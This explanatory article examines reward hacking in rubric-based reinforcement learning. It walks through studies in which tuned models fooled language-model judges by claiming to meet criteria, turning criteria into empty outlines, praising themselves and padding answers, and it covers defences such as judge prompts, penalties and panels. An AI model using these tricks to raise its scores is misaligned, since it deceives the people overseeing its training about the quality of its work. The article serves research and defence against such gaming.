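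The claims also reduced the training signal from the rubric score. At step 600, the judge gave all eight answers full marks on 41.2 per cent of the imitating model's prompts. GRPO relies on score differences between answers to the same prompt, so the rubric score provided no signal on those prompts, whether the answers were good or empty.

In a separate run, the researchers asked the teacher for a complete answer without telling it to maximise the score. The tuned model learned to turn the rubric's criteria into instructions for the reader. When asked why solid-state drives do not need defragmenting, it wrote an outline that told the reader to provide a quantitative example and discuss the performance implications, but it did neither itself. The judge gave the outline 30 points out of 30.

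By step 896, 42.6 per cent of this model's answers had at least five bullet points that began with words such as "Discuss" or "Provide". Some of these answers may have been legitimate advice rather than empty outlines. Regrading lowered the model's average score from 0.677 to 0.362.

Wang, Shi and colleagues suspect that some of the teacher's answers contained claims of compliance alongside real content, and that reinforcement learning made the claims more common. They did not test this by removing the claims from the examples. Their explanation fits the change from claims to outlines when the teacher's instructions changed, and the finding of Lyu and colleagues that a model first exploits tricks it already produces.

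The refund company could create this problem itself. AWS recommends supervised fine-tuning first if the starting model earns no reward, and the company might have another model write the examples with the rubric in its prompt. Those examples could echo the rubric, so it would be worth searching them for phrases such as "this complete and accurate reply" before training on them.

### Two defences against self-praise

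He and colleagues added two criteria to every rubric. The first required the response to be clean, "without any weird artifacts such as very verbose self-evaluation", and the second required it to be complete, with its last sentence not cut off. A response that failed either criterion would earn nothing.

He and colleagues report that the added criteria fully solved the problem, but their evidence is again a pair of examples. Both answer a request for kindergarten jokes about numbers, about half of which should mention fruit or vegetables. Without the criteria, the model followed most of the jokes with a note on the requirements it met, claimed that about half mentioned fruit or vegetables (four of the five did), and then repeated the whole set more than once. With the criteria, it wrote five jokes and stopped. All five mentioned fruit or vegetables, so this answer also missed the instruction,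 but the model did not claim to have followed it.

The fine-tuned judge probably helped. Its agreement with human graders, measured by the F1 score (where 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.728, compared with 0.515 before fine-tuning. He and colleagues do not report how much each defence contributed. With both in place, the tuned model improved from 51.4 to 58.1 per cent on their own test, which another language model graded. On IFEval, which is graded by code, its score was already 89.9 and rose to 90.0.

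Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, used a harsher penalty. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on tasks that included creative writing and emotional support. In the early runs, the model quickly learned to raise its scores without improving. The researchers collected answers with unusually high scores, looked for recurring patterns, and wrote a separate defence rubric for the later stages of training. It looks for two things:

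- opening praise, in which the first sentence compliments the user's question, as in "This is a great question"
- self-evaluation, in which the answer praises itself, for example as well structured or comprehensive.

The instructions distinguish these from ordinary praise. For example, "Artificial intelligence is an interesting field" does not count as opening praise, because it compliments the subject and not the question. An answer with either feature gets a null score, whatever its other merits. Huang and colleagues call this a deterministic filter, but the instructions they print are a prompt for a language model, so the filter could presumably make mistakes too.

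The paper reports that the defence prevented sudden jumps in reward and allowed longer training, but it gives no figures for this. The final model gained an average of 5.2 points across seven tests, but that gain reflects the whole training method, not the defence alone.

A small penalty might not have been enough. Suppose the refund company adds a fourth criterion, "the reply does not praise itself", with a weight of 0.3. A reply that fools the judge on the other three but fails this one scores 2.0 / 2.3, or about 0.87. An honest reply that gives the amount and apologises but omits the date scores 1.6 / 2.3, or about 0.70, so training still favours the self-praise. Under Huang and colleagues' rule, the self-praising reply gets 0 and the honest one keeps its original 0.65. Under He and colleagues' all-or-nothing reward, both get 0, so the model learns nothing from comparing them.

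A good reply can also get a null score because of one unnecessary sentence. Neither defence is designed to catch empty outlines or copied keywords, and the model might find wording that the filter misses. He and colleagues saw no sign of the model doing this, but they don't report searching for it systematically.

### Why would a judge accept the claim?

An answer's claim to meet the rubric may sway the judge because the judge reads the rubric and the answer in the same context. If the answer says "The response meets the rubric criteria", that sentence closely resembles the verdict the judge is about to write. A person marking an exam would discount a student's note that the essay deserves full marks, but a language model may not keep the answer's words separate from its own.

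Wang, Shi and colleagues guard against this by telling the judge, in their GPT-4o-mini prompt, to treat the answer as untrusted quoted material. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) takes the related precaution of showing the judge only the context that each criterion needs. Neither isolates the effect of shared context. A direct test would be to delete the answer's claim that it meets the rubric, leave the rest unchanged and measure how far the score falls.

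Another possible reason is that checking a claim takes more work than recognising a phrase. To check the refund amount, the judge must find the figure in the reply and compare it with the one in the order record. The regrading experiment offers some support. The original prompt required only a true or false on each criterion, with no explanation. When the new prompt required quotations, the same model, Qwen3-32B, removed nearly half the credit, so it could often distinguish a claim from the content when instructed to check. But the new prompt also included an instruction to ignore claims, which might have been enough by itself to cause the drop. A program that then removed credit for missing or empty quotations lowered the average only from 0.422 to 0.404.

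Liu and Wang give a clearer case, a request for an answer with at least 15 letter p's. One answer had 16 and the other had 13. Rubric-ARM, which judges only by reading, preferred the one with 13 in all three repeats, whichever answer came first. ReVeR counted with a program, whose result no claim in an answer can change, and chose correctly six times out of six.

Models don't always learn to hack a judge that cannot run code. Rubric-RM also judges by reading alone, but the model trained against it explicitly claimed compliance in only one of 541 answers.

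A judge can also give an answer credit just for staying on topic, even if the answer never claims to meet the criterion. Fan and Yoon warn against both mistakes in their judge prompt, which states that neither topical overlap nor confidence shows that an answer meets a criterion.

### Headings that help the reader

Restating the criteria can be good writing. A customer who wants to know how much their refund will be and when it will arrive may be glad of a reply with the headings "Refund amount" and "When the money will arrive". A company that penalised every resemblance to the rubric would discourage clear replies, because a sensible rubric covers what customers want to know.

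The text after a heading determines whether the question is answered. "Refund amount: $38" answers it, but "Refund amount: as stated in the order record" doesn't. Wang, Shi and colleagues build this distinction into their GPT-4o-mini prompt. For each criterion, the judge decides whether an ordinary grader would pass the answer, and whether the answer still deserves to pass once the judge disregards shortcuts aimed at the grader. Where a particular passage supports the criterion, the judge must copy it exactly and give its line number, and a program checks that the quotation is in the answer. They tell the judge not to penalise headings, summaries or an outline that the answer later fills in, and not to let a self-praising sentence cancel real evidence elsewhere. This last instruction is the opposite of Huang and colleagues' null score.

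Quotations are better evidence for amounts and dates than for tone. No single line proves that a reply is professional throughout, so the prompt lets the judge cite the whole response without quoting anything. This makes a false claim of professional tone harder to catch than a false claim to have stated the amount. Wang, Shi and colleagues also used the strict prompts only to grade answers, not to train a model, so a model trained against them might learn to get around them too.

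Other judge prompts have the judge check whether the structure is useful. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) scores necessity from 1 to 7, with 7 for an answer that would be noticeably weaker if any one part were removed. *PReMISE* (2026) lists elaborate headers and tables over thin content as a warning sign. Either could help identify the empty headings in the refund example, though a strict necessity score might also penalize a heading that repeats the sentence below it but helps a hurried customer.

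For a simpler comparison, the refund company could take a sample of replies, remove the headings and any sentences about the reply's own quality, and have the judge score both versions on each criterion. If "Refund amount: $38" becomes "We have refunded $38", the reply should keep its credit for stating the amount. If it loses that credit when a heading or a claim about quality is removed, the judge was rewarding the wording. The tone score could change for legitimate reasons, so support managers would still need to read some of the pairs.

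## When the score rises and quality does not, is the judge or the rubric at fault?

Stripping out headings and self-praise reveals a judge that misapplies the rubric. But a judge can apply every criterion correctly and still reward a worse answer. Suppose the refund company expands its rubric to thirty criteria, covering the returns policy, the complaints procedure and how card payments work. A two-page reply could cover enough to meet twenty-eight of them but not mention the $38 until near the end. An accurate judge would score it highly, although most customers would prefer the two-sentence version.

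*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, by Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI (2026), tried to separate the judge's faults from the rubric's. It compared verdicts from the judge used in training, a reference panel of three stronger models that read the same rubric, and the same three models without the rubric. If the training judge gives credit that the panel refuses, the judge is probably at fault. If the panel prefers the trained model's answers when it has the rubric but the untrained model's answers when it doesn't, the rubric is more likely at fault.

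### A weak judge, a strong judge and a panel

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO, sampling 16 answers per prompt. In the four main runs, either GPT-4o-mini (the weak judge) or GPT-OSS-120B (the strong one) graded answers to medical or science questions. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 made up the panel. Every judge received the same instructions, so differences between their verdicts come from the judge models.

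The prompts and rubrics came from *RubricHub* (2026), a collection of about 110,000 questions with automatically generated rubrics. Its medical rubrics average more than 30 criteria.

Before training, each candidate judge graded the untrained model's answers to 1,000 prompts in each field. Mahmoud and colleagues compared each judge's verdict on every criterion with the panel's majority verdict.

| Judge and field | Agreement with panel (%) | Undeserved credit (% of all criteria) | Credit wrongly refused (% of all criteria) |
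|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, medicine | 82.9 | 10.3 | 6.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini, science | 75.8 | 19.8 | 4.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medicine | 92.1 | 4.8 | 3.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, science | 92.1 | 5.5 | 2.4 |

Both judges wrongly gave credit more often than they wrongly withheld it. So did an open-weight Qwen judge, which was much less accurate than either.

### Counting undeserved credit

Mahmoud and colleagues then measured how much of the tuned model's progress the panel would recognise. They compared the training judge's verdicts at successive checkpoints and picked out the criteria that had newly earned credit. The exploitation rate is the weighted share of this new credit that all three panel members reject:

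$$\text{exploitation rate}=\frac{\sum_{k\in N} w_k\,J_k}{\sum_{k\in N} w_k}$$

Here $N$ is the set of newly credited criteria, $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $J_k$ is 1 if the whole panel rejects it and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the refund company has a rubric with ten criteria. At one checkpoint, the judge credits a reply with four of them. At the next, the model's new reply to the same request keeps three of the four, loses one and gains five. The tenth criterion earns nothing at either checkpoint. Only the five gains count:

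| Newly credited criterion | Weight | Panel members who reject it |
|---|---|---|
| States the amount and the date it will arrive | 3 | 3 |
| Explains how to dispute the amount | 2 | 3 |
| Says whether to return the kettle | 1 | 2 |
| Apologises | 1 | 0 |
| Gives a contact address | 1 | 0 |

The new credit has a total weight of 8, and the panel unanimously rejected 5 of it, so the exploitation rate is 5/8, or 62.5 per cent. The kettle criterion doesn't count as exploited, because one panel member accepted it. Under a majority rule it would count, and the rate would be 75 per cent. The rate excludes the three criteria that kept their credit, even if the judge was wrong about them at both checkpoints.

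In the study, the rate pools the criteria of 300 evaluation prompts.

| Field | Weak judge: start → end of training (%) | Strong judge: range during training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 39 → 65 | 15–21 |
| Science | 63 → 75 | 19–28 |

By the end of the medical run with GPT-4o-mini, then, the panel unanimously rejected about two thirds of the new credit.

The rate starts at 39 per cent, though GPT-4o-mini gave undeserved credit on only 10 per cent of medical criteria, because the rate is a share of the credits given, not of all criteria. The panel scored the untrained model at about 0.25, so roughly 25 criteria in 100 deserved credit. GPT-4o-mini would miss about 7 of those and wrongly credit about 10 others, for a total of 28 credits. Ten wrong credits out of 28 is 36 per cent, close to the reported 39. The same estimate for GPT-OSS-120B is 5 out of 27, or 19 per cent, which is within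 its reported range.

This calculation ignores weights and covers all credit, not just new credit. In science it gives 43 per cent for the weak judge, well short of the reported 63. Even so, it suggests that much of the initial rate comes from ordinary judging errors that existed before training. The rise from 39 to 65 is better evidence that training made the problem worse.

Some of that rise could have occurred even if the model had learned no tricks. A model first learns to meet the criteria it can really satisfy, and the rest are harder, so a growing share of new credit would be mistaken. But the strong judge's rate did not climb in the same way, although the model trained against it also had to move on to harder criteria.

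Tuning a larger model did not prevent the problem. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the weak-judge medical run with the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. The larger models earned higher scores from the panel, but at all three sizes the exploitation rate began near 39 per cent and rose by about 25 percentage points.

### The point where improvement stopped

The exploitation rate describes new credit, so it can rise while the answers as a whole are still improving. To find the point where improvement stopped, Mahmoud and colleagues tested the medical models on 1,000 HealthBench conversations, with GPT-4.1 as the grader. HealthBench is a partly independent check because the models had not trained on its physician-written criteria.

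| Training step | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| 100 | 0.255 | 0.266 |
| 200 | 0.293 | 0.303 |
| 350 | 0.285 | 0.319 |
| 450 | 0.277 | 0.316 |

For the first 200 steps, the two models improved by similar amounts. After that, the weak-judge model got worse, and by step 450 it had lost about a fifth of its gain. The strong-judge model continued to improve until step 350 and then levelled off. The panel's scores for the weak-judge model also rose, from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, and then fell to 0.36 by step 450.

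A weak judge can therefore be useful for part of a run. Even at the end, the model trained with it did better on HealthBench than the untrained model. But the customer can't tell when to stop from the weak judge's score, because choosing a checkpoint by that score selects one near the end of the run.

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal for when to stop training that doesn't require a judge. They have the tuned model write an answer with the rubric in its prompt, then measure the probability the model assigns to that answer with and without the rubric. They call the difference the self-internalization gap. The gap narrows as the model learns to write such answers without being shown the rubric, and widens again if training starts to pull the model towards something else.

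Within each of the four main runs, the signal's correlation with the panel's score was between 0.91 and 0.97. In the weak-judge medical runs, selecting checkpoints by the signal led to the panel's best checkpoint for the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models, and to one 75 steps too early for the 32-billion-parameter model. The panel's scores for these checkpoints were at most 0.13 per cent below its best, compared with 0.45 to 1.81 per cent below for checkpoints selected by the training judge's score.

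The method requires the model's probabilities for a given text, which a hosted service may not provide. It also uses rubric-guided answers as the target, so it would not detect a rubric with the wrong criteria.

In the same experiment, the untrained medical model scored 0.75 with the panel when it had the rubric in its prompt. The trained checkpoints, which did not have the rubric in their prompts, all scored 0.38 or lower. A customer might want to know this before paying for training. Writing a separate rubric for every future question would rarely be practical, but the refund company has one rubric for all its requests and could put it in the prompt.

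### Mistakes that earned credit

To learn how the judges went wrong, Mahmoud and colleagues took criteria that the training judge had credited and the whole panel had rejected. GPT-5.4 read the explanations on both sides and wrote one sentence on the cause of each mistake, and a smaller model, GPT-5.4-nano, sorted the sentences into types. Most fell under three headings, which the refund rubric can illustrate:

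- **Part of a compound criterion accepted.** The criterion asks for the amount and the date. The reply gives the amount, and the judge passes it.
- **Unstated content inferred.** The criterion asks whether the customer should return the kettle. The reply says "there is nothing more you need to do", and the judge takes this as a no.
- **Related content taken as a match.** The criterion asks how to dispute the amount. The reply explains how to leave feedback.

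The judges are instructed to fail a criterion with several requirements if any one is missing, so a judge that accepts only some of them is not following its instructions. The exception is a list introduced by a phrase such as "for example", where one item is enough. A weak judge might wrongly apply that exception to other lists.

Giving an answer credit for something it only implies is harder to call a mistake. A sensible customer would probably understand that the kettle can stay where it is. In *ClinConsensus* (2026), two groups of physicians graded the same 82,500 rubric decisions on Chinese medical answers, and their larger disagreements often involved plausible answers that left something implicit, such as when to seek emergency care.

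The three types of mistake occurred in similar proportions with the weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and the strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. The stronger judge seems to make the same sorts of mistakes, only fewer of them. A customer who moves to a better judge should still check compound criteria first.

### How far does a stronger judge help?

The strong judge in these runs gave less undeserved credit and produced a better model. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) reports a similar pattern in mathematics, where the correct answer is known. Wang trained two small Qwen2.5 models on school-level problems against eight judges, none of which saw a reference answer. The largest Qwen2.5 judge, with 7 billion parameters, accepted 16 to 22 per cent of wrong answers at the start and about half by steps 101 to 150. By then the other judges, most of them weaker, accepted between 76 and 99 per cent.

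The answers that fooled these judges looked like ordinary solutions. In one, the model correctly worked out that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures but added them up to 31 instead of 41, and the 7-billion-parameter judge accepted the answer.

Although that judge was fooled less often, training with it still did little to improve accuracy. None of the 12 pairings of model and judge raised average accuracy on held-out problems by more than 4 percentage points at any stage. When the larger model was rewarded directly for correct answers, its accuracy rose by 5.4 points, so the judges were probably limiting its improvement. The smaller model did not clearly improve even with correct rewards. A judge's size also did not reliably predict its resistance to being fooled. Judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters from three different families ranged from fairly resistant to almost completely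 fooled.

GPT-OSS-120B has been less robust elsewhere. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), a Llama model with only 8 billion parameters learned, given enough training, to write answers that fooled both GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-4.1. The runs at Scale AI ended after about 475 steps, and a longer run against the strong medical judge might also have led to exploitation, which can begin late. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, the score from a trained mathematics judge began to diverge sharply from GPT-4o's only after about 450 steps.

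### Can the panel decide what counts as a mistake?

The exploitation rate is based on the assumption that the panel is right whenever it rejects unanimously. The panel members agree on 95 to 97 per cent of criteria, but they could all make the same mistakes. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying a rubric made language-model judges agree more with one another without making them agree more with people.

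Mahmoud and colleagues therefore compared the judges with human experts, who had marked about 3,200 criteria in each field as pass or fail. They measured agreement with macro-F1, which averages a judge's accuracy on passes and on fails so that the more common verdict doesn't dominate.

| Grader | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 76.3 | 74.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 80.2 | 80.1 |
| Individual panel members | 79.7–80.9 | 79.4–81.3 |
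| Panel, when unanimous in rejecting | 80.5 | 80.3 |

The weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, clearly agrees with the experts least, while the strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agrees with them about as well as the panel does. When GPT-OSS-120B credits a criterion that the panel rejects, the experts might side with either, so its exploitation rate of 15 to 28 per cent may partly measure disagreement between equally good graders. The rise under GPT-4o-mini is harder to explain this way, especially since HealthBench scores also fell.

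The experts had marked answers by GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, under different rubrics. Their labels show that the panel is a competent grader in general, but not that it can spot mistakes in answers from a model trained for hundreds of steps to score well with a judge.

Mahmoud and colleagues consider their rates a conservative lower bound, because a criterion isn't counted if even one panel member dissents. The rates are a lower bound only if the panel isn't systematically stricter than people, and the evidence from other medical judges is mixed. In *MedRealMM* (2026), a test built from Chinese online consultations, physicians seemed more willing than the model judges to say that an answer contained something the rubric asked for. If the panel is similar, some of the credit it rejected was deserved. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) found the opposite on 50 answers, where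 all four model judges were more lenient than the stricter of two clinicians. Adding more judges did not help in that study. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a comparison with clinicians in which pooling the verdicts of several judges brought only limited improvement.

### When every judge follows the rubric

To look for faults in the rubric, Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers from the medical model trained with the strong judge with the untrained model's answers on 500 prompts. With the rubric, the three panel models preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of prompts. Without it, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4 per cent. Excluding ties, the two majority verdicts could be compared on 432 prompts, and on 304 of these the panel preferred the trained model with the rubric and the untrained model without it.

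The rubric-free judges also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities.

| Quality | Untrained | Trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

Only completeness improved. The three judges agreed on the direction of change in completeness, correctness, conciseness, relevance and overall quality. Each judge preferred the untrained model on 68 to 73 per cent of prompts.

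The same comparison across all four runs gives a rough estimate of how much of the decline came from the judge and how much from the rubric. In medicine, overall quality fell by 2.26 points after training with the weak judge and by 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31. The better judge therefore removed more than half of the decline in medicine and about four fifths of it in science. The rubric accounts for at most the remainder, since the strong judge made mistakes too. The two faults may also compound each other, because a rubric that encourages long lists gives a weak judge more chances to err.

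### What the rubrics left out

Mahmoud and colleagues suspected that the rubrics focused much more on what an answer should contain than on what it should avoid. They had a language model sort 12,956 criteria into two groups. Presence-based criteria reward an answer for including something, such as three symptoms or a recommendation to see a doctor. Absence-based criteria require an answer to avoid something, such as false statements or invented eligibility rules.

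| Type of criterion | Share of weight (%) | Met before training (%) | Met after training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| States a specific fact | 49.4 | 21.1 | 33.7 |
| Lists several items | 17.9 | 28.0 | 46.1 |
| Meets a style requirement | 11.3 | 54.2 | 59.9 |
| Includes a safety disclaimer | 8.4 | 25.6 | 60.4 |
| Mentions a topic | 3.3 | 35.0 | 58.4 |
| **All presence-based** | **90.2** | **27.6** | **42.5** |
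| Respects a prohibition | 5.0 | 59.4 | 53.0 |
| Contains no errors | 3.6 | 36.2 | 39.1 |
| **All absence-based** | **8.6** | **51.6** | **49.6** |

(The remaining weight belongs to criteria that fit neither group.)

The largest gains came on criteria that were easy to meet. The share of disclaimer criteria met more than doubled, and a model can add "please consult a healthcare provider" to nearly any medical answer. The share met for specific facts, which require knowledge, rose by a third as many percentage points.

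A rubric can end up this way because someone writing criteria for a question about anaemia can list the facts that belong in a good answer, but not every false or irrelevant statement that doesn't. The refund company would have the same trouble, since it could write "states the refund amount" as a criterion but couldn't list every promise a reply shouldn't make.

The trained answers were much longer, averaging 5,778 characters against 2,086 before training. Longer answers made more factual claims, and more of those claims were wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues checked whether length and errors rose with presence-based credit by following each prompt through eight checkpoints. They subtracted each prompt's average so that hard prompts, which have both low scores and many errors, would not distort the result. As answers met more presence-based criteria, they tended to become longer (a correlation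 of 0.53) and to contain more incorrect claims (0.20). Absence-based criteria showed no relation to length.

Presence-based credit had almost no correlation (−0.01) with the error rate, the share of claims that were wrong. This suggests that optimizing for the rubric led the model to make more claims, with about the same error rate as before. That is still bad for a patient, who has more false statements to act on, but it is a different failure from learning to make things up.

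These are correlations from one training run for each setting, and Mahmoud and colleagues do not claim that the imbalance caused the decline. They found a weaker form of the same pattern on HealthBench, where overall quality fell by 0.24 points. They connect this to HealthBench's better-balanced rubrics, which put 22.5 per cent of the weight on absence-based criteria. But that balance can't explain why the ratings fell less, because the model was the same one, trained on the same lopsided rubrics, and the judges who rated overall quality never saw HealthBench's criteria. A more likely reason is that the model's answers grew less on HealthBench questions, by a factor of 1.7 instead of 2.8.

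### Missing criteria or faulty addition?

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) repeated the medical result with a different model and judge, using three random seeds. It trained Qwen3-4B on RubricHub's medical prompts, with one of ByteDance's Doubao models as the judge, and used DeepSeek-V4-Pro to measure coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the usual HealthBench score, based on criteria written for each conversation. Appropriateness is the score on a separate set of criteria that physicians had agreed on, such as stating an emergency referral clearly instead of burying it. Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but cut appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0, and appropriateness fell by a similar amount for every seed. When told "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote more than 10,000 characters and met neither of the physicians' criteria for that case.

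The untrained model's score of 54.1 somewhat overstates its quality, because short, cautious answers rate well on appropriateness even though they omit much of what the rubric requires.

The paper blames the practice of adding up rubric points to get the reward, which lets an answer that misses the one thing that matters make up the points elsewhere. The researchers demonstrated this before any training by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and having the training judge grade them again. On a 100-point scale, naming an extra item from the rubric without discussing it raised the score by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important piece of advice lowered it by 0.9, about the same size as the change from harmless rewording. Recommending an unnecessary high-risk test barely changed the score, because the rubric had no criterion against it.

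They then changed one part of the reward at a time and trained again.

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Criteria scored one by one and added | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| The same, with the answer limit halved | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| The same, with critical criteria weighted more heavily | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| The same, with one criterion added for answering what was asked | 34.2 | 33.7 |
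| The same criteria in groups, with credit only for a complete group | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall score for the whole checklist | 36.7 | 34.9 |

Halving the limit made answers 42 per cent shorter but barely more appropriate, so length seems to be a symptom here. A judge's preference for longer answers of equal quality is a separate problem. Grouping the criteria recovered about a third of the loss. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because grouping changed only how the verdicts were combined.

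The researchers present their result as an alternative to the idea that rubrics leave too much out, but their table supports both explanations. Adding a single criterion, which asked the answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking, helped almost as much as regrouping the criteria. They discount this result because the new criterion closely resembles what the physicians' criteria measure, but one would also expect that resemblance if the original rubric had left something out. Combining the extra criterion with their full method, which also rewrites each group and states what would make it fail, raised appropriateness to 43.1. That is still 11 points below the untrained model, so the two repairs leave part of the decline unexplained.

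Overall, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's measure of appropriateness agreed with physicians almost as much as they agreed with one another (0.62 against 0.65), but the gap was wider on criteria about complex responses (0.45 against 0.57).

### Are rubric-free judges a fair standard?

The case against the rubric depends on trusting judges that don't use it, but those judges also follow instructions. Mahmoud and colleagues had their rubric-free judges rate five categories, two of which, conciseness and relevance, penalise extra material. They also told the judges to score an answer that lists many items with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate one. Judges with these instructions had reason to mark down a model that had nearly tripled the length of its answers.

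The instructions can't fully explain the preference for the short answers. The trained answers did contain more false claims, and medical judges usually prefer longer answers. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that doubling the length of an answer to one set of medical questions was associated with a gain of 0.59 in its rubric score and 1.31 places in the judges' rankings. Judges who favor length would need a substantial reason to prefer the short answers.

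Rubric-free judges also disagree with each other, which is a more serious problem. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* used two such judges to compare answers from the trained and untrained models in four fields, showing each pair in both orders. The table gives the share of decided comparisons that the untrained model won.

| Field | DeepSeek-V4-Pro (%) | GPT-5.6-luna (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7 | 93.6 |
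| Science | 1.2 | 90.3 |
| Dialogue | 24.3 | 44.9 |
| Writing | 0.0 | 1.4 |

A researcher who judged the science answers only with DeepSeek-V4-Pro would have concluded that training was a clear success, while one who judged the same answers only with GPT-5.6-luna would have concluded that it was a failure. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the split to how the two judges weigh completeness against length. When DeepSeek-V4-Pro checked the answers separately for redundancy, it failed nearly all the trained ones that it had preferred, so it had detected the padding but given more weight to the extra content.

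The medical result is the firmest of the four because both judges and all three models on the Scale AI panel preferred the untrained model. The writing result shows that training on summed criteria can also produce answers that rubric-free judges overwhelmingly prefer.

The people who will use the answers should decide how much weight to give completeness, and the evidence from doctors is mixed. In *MedArena* (2026), clinicians compared answers to their own questions and most often preferred one for its depth and detail, although length by itself did not explain their choices. In *Editing with AI* (2025), doctors who edited model-written replies to patients often tried to shorten them. Replies they wrote from scratch averaged 90 characters, compared with 335 for the edited ones. A clinician looking something up may want more detail than a patient does.

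Doctors and language models may apply different standards for a complete answer. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked three models to find medical answers that lacked important information. The models did little better than chance. When a model called an answer incomplete and the clinician disagreed, the information it flagged as missing was usually inessential. If the models that generated RubricHub's criteria had the same tendency, the rubrics would require material that clinicians consider unnecessary, and a judge that applied them perfectly would reward answers for including it.

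Neither Mahmoud and colleagues nor *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports having physicians directly compare answers from the trained and untrained models. The 304 medical prompts on which the rubric and the rubric-free judges disagreed would be a good place to start that comparison.

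## What does a vague rubric leave to the judge?

DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6-luna reached opposite verdicts on the same science answers, apparently because they weighed completeness against length differently. The refund company's original rubric leaves its judge just as free, because the judge has to return a number without a definition of what counts as professional.

Many rubric terms have several legitimate readings, and as *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) points out, a judge that applies such a term must choose one. The company's support managers might think that a professional reply gets to the point, while the judge might give a higher score to a reply that opens with "Dear valued customer" and closes with two sentences of regret. Training would then push the model towards a standard the company never chose.

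A judge's defaults may partly reflect what most people liked in its training data. *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling* (2025) tested Qwen3 models as judges with explicit criteria. The models were consistently less accurate when a criterion went against the majority's preference than when it agreed with it.

Explicit wording doesn't always override a judge's habits. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) kept medical answers fixed and reversed the meaning of the criterion, so every verdict should have flipped between "met" and "not met". The judge, Qwen2.5-7B, changed its verdict on only 16.8 per cent of one model's answers and 32.2 per cent of another's. When they kept the criterion fixed and swapped an answer that met it for one that didn't, the verdict changed in 37.7 per cent of 493 pairs. Another small model wrote the reversed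 criteria and the paired answers. The researchers checked them by hand, but some of the failures may still come from poor reversals. A larger judge would probably do better.

### Vagueness, omission and contradiction

Vagueness is only one of the faults a rubric can have, and the repairs differ.

| Fault | Example from the refund company | Who decides the score | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness: a term without a test | "Professional tone" | The judge, by its own standard | Say what passes and what fails |
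| Omission: a fault that no criterion mentions | The reply offers a voucher the company never approved | Nobody, so the fault costs nothing | Add a criterion |
| Contradiction: criteria that no reply can meet together | "Use at most 20 words" and "explain how to dispute the amount, return the kettle and contact us" | The judge or the scoring formula, by choosing which criterion gives way | State which criterion comes first |

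A better judge helps least with omission. In an example from Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, an answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France and then places it in Asia. The rubric checks only the capital, so the answer gets full marks. (Mahmoud and colleagues' rubrics, which mostly listed things to include, left a lot of room for this.)

A milder and more common form of contradiction arises when each of two replies is better on some criteria and the rubric doesn't state how to trade them off. In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested how judges handle this. To rule out reading errors, they gave the judges only a list of which answer was ahead on each of five criteria, not the answers themselves. A judge could name a winner only if that answer was ahead on at least one criterion and behind on none. If the criteria conflicted, the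 judge had to reply that the winner was undetermined, and the instructions banned counting up the criteria to pick one.

Six open-weight judges, with reasoning switched off, got every clear case right. On the 1,345 conflicts, they named a winner anyway in 9 to 81 per cent of cases, depending on the judge. When Pan and colleagues swapped the order of the two answers, the judges picked the same answer again 577 times. All 577 choices favoured the answer that was ahead on more criteria, although the instructions had banned deciding that way.

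With reasoning switched on, the three judges tested broke the rule only twice in 9,720 judgments. But reasoning couldn't supply a trade-off that the rubric left out. When GPT-6.1-sol read full answers under a rubric with no stated trade-off, it named a winner in 29.8 per cent of 400 conflicts without stating the assumption that decided the choice.

Counting the criteria each reply meets would be a bad rule for the refund company. A reply with the right amount but no date or apology would lose, two criteria to one, to a reply with a date and an apology but the wrong amount. Under the company's weights, the two replies tie at 0.5.

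### Rewriting the refund rubric

The company could repair its rubric in three steps. Nobody has trained a model against these versions, so the last two columns of the table are predictions based on the failures already described.

| Version | Wording | Shortcut it removes | Shortcut that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | "Score 0 to 10 for accuracy, completeness and professional tone." | – | Length, formality, and the claim "this reply is accurate and complete" |
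| Step 1: name the content | "The reply states the refund amount, says when the money will arrive, and apologises." | Sounding thorough in general | "Refund amount: as stated in the order record", and "soon" as a date |
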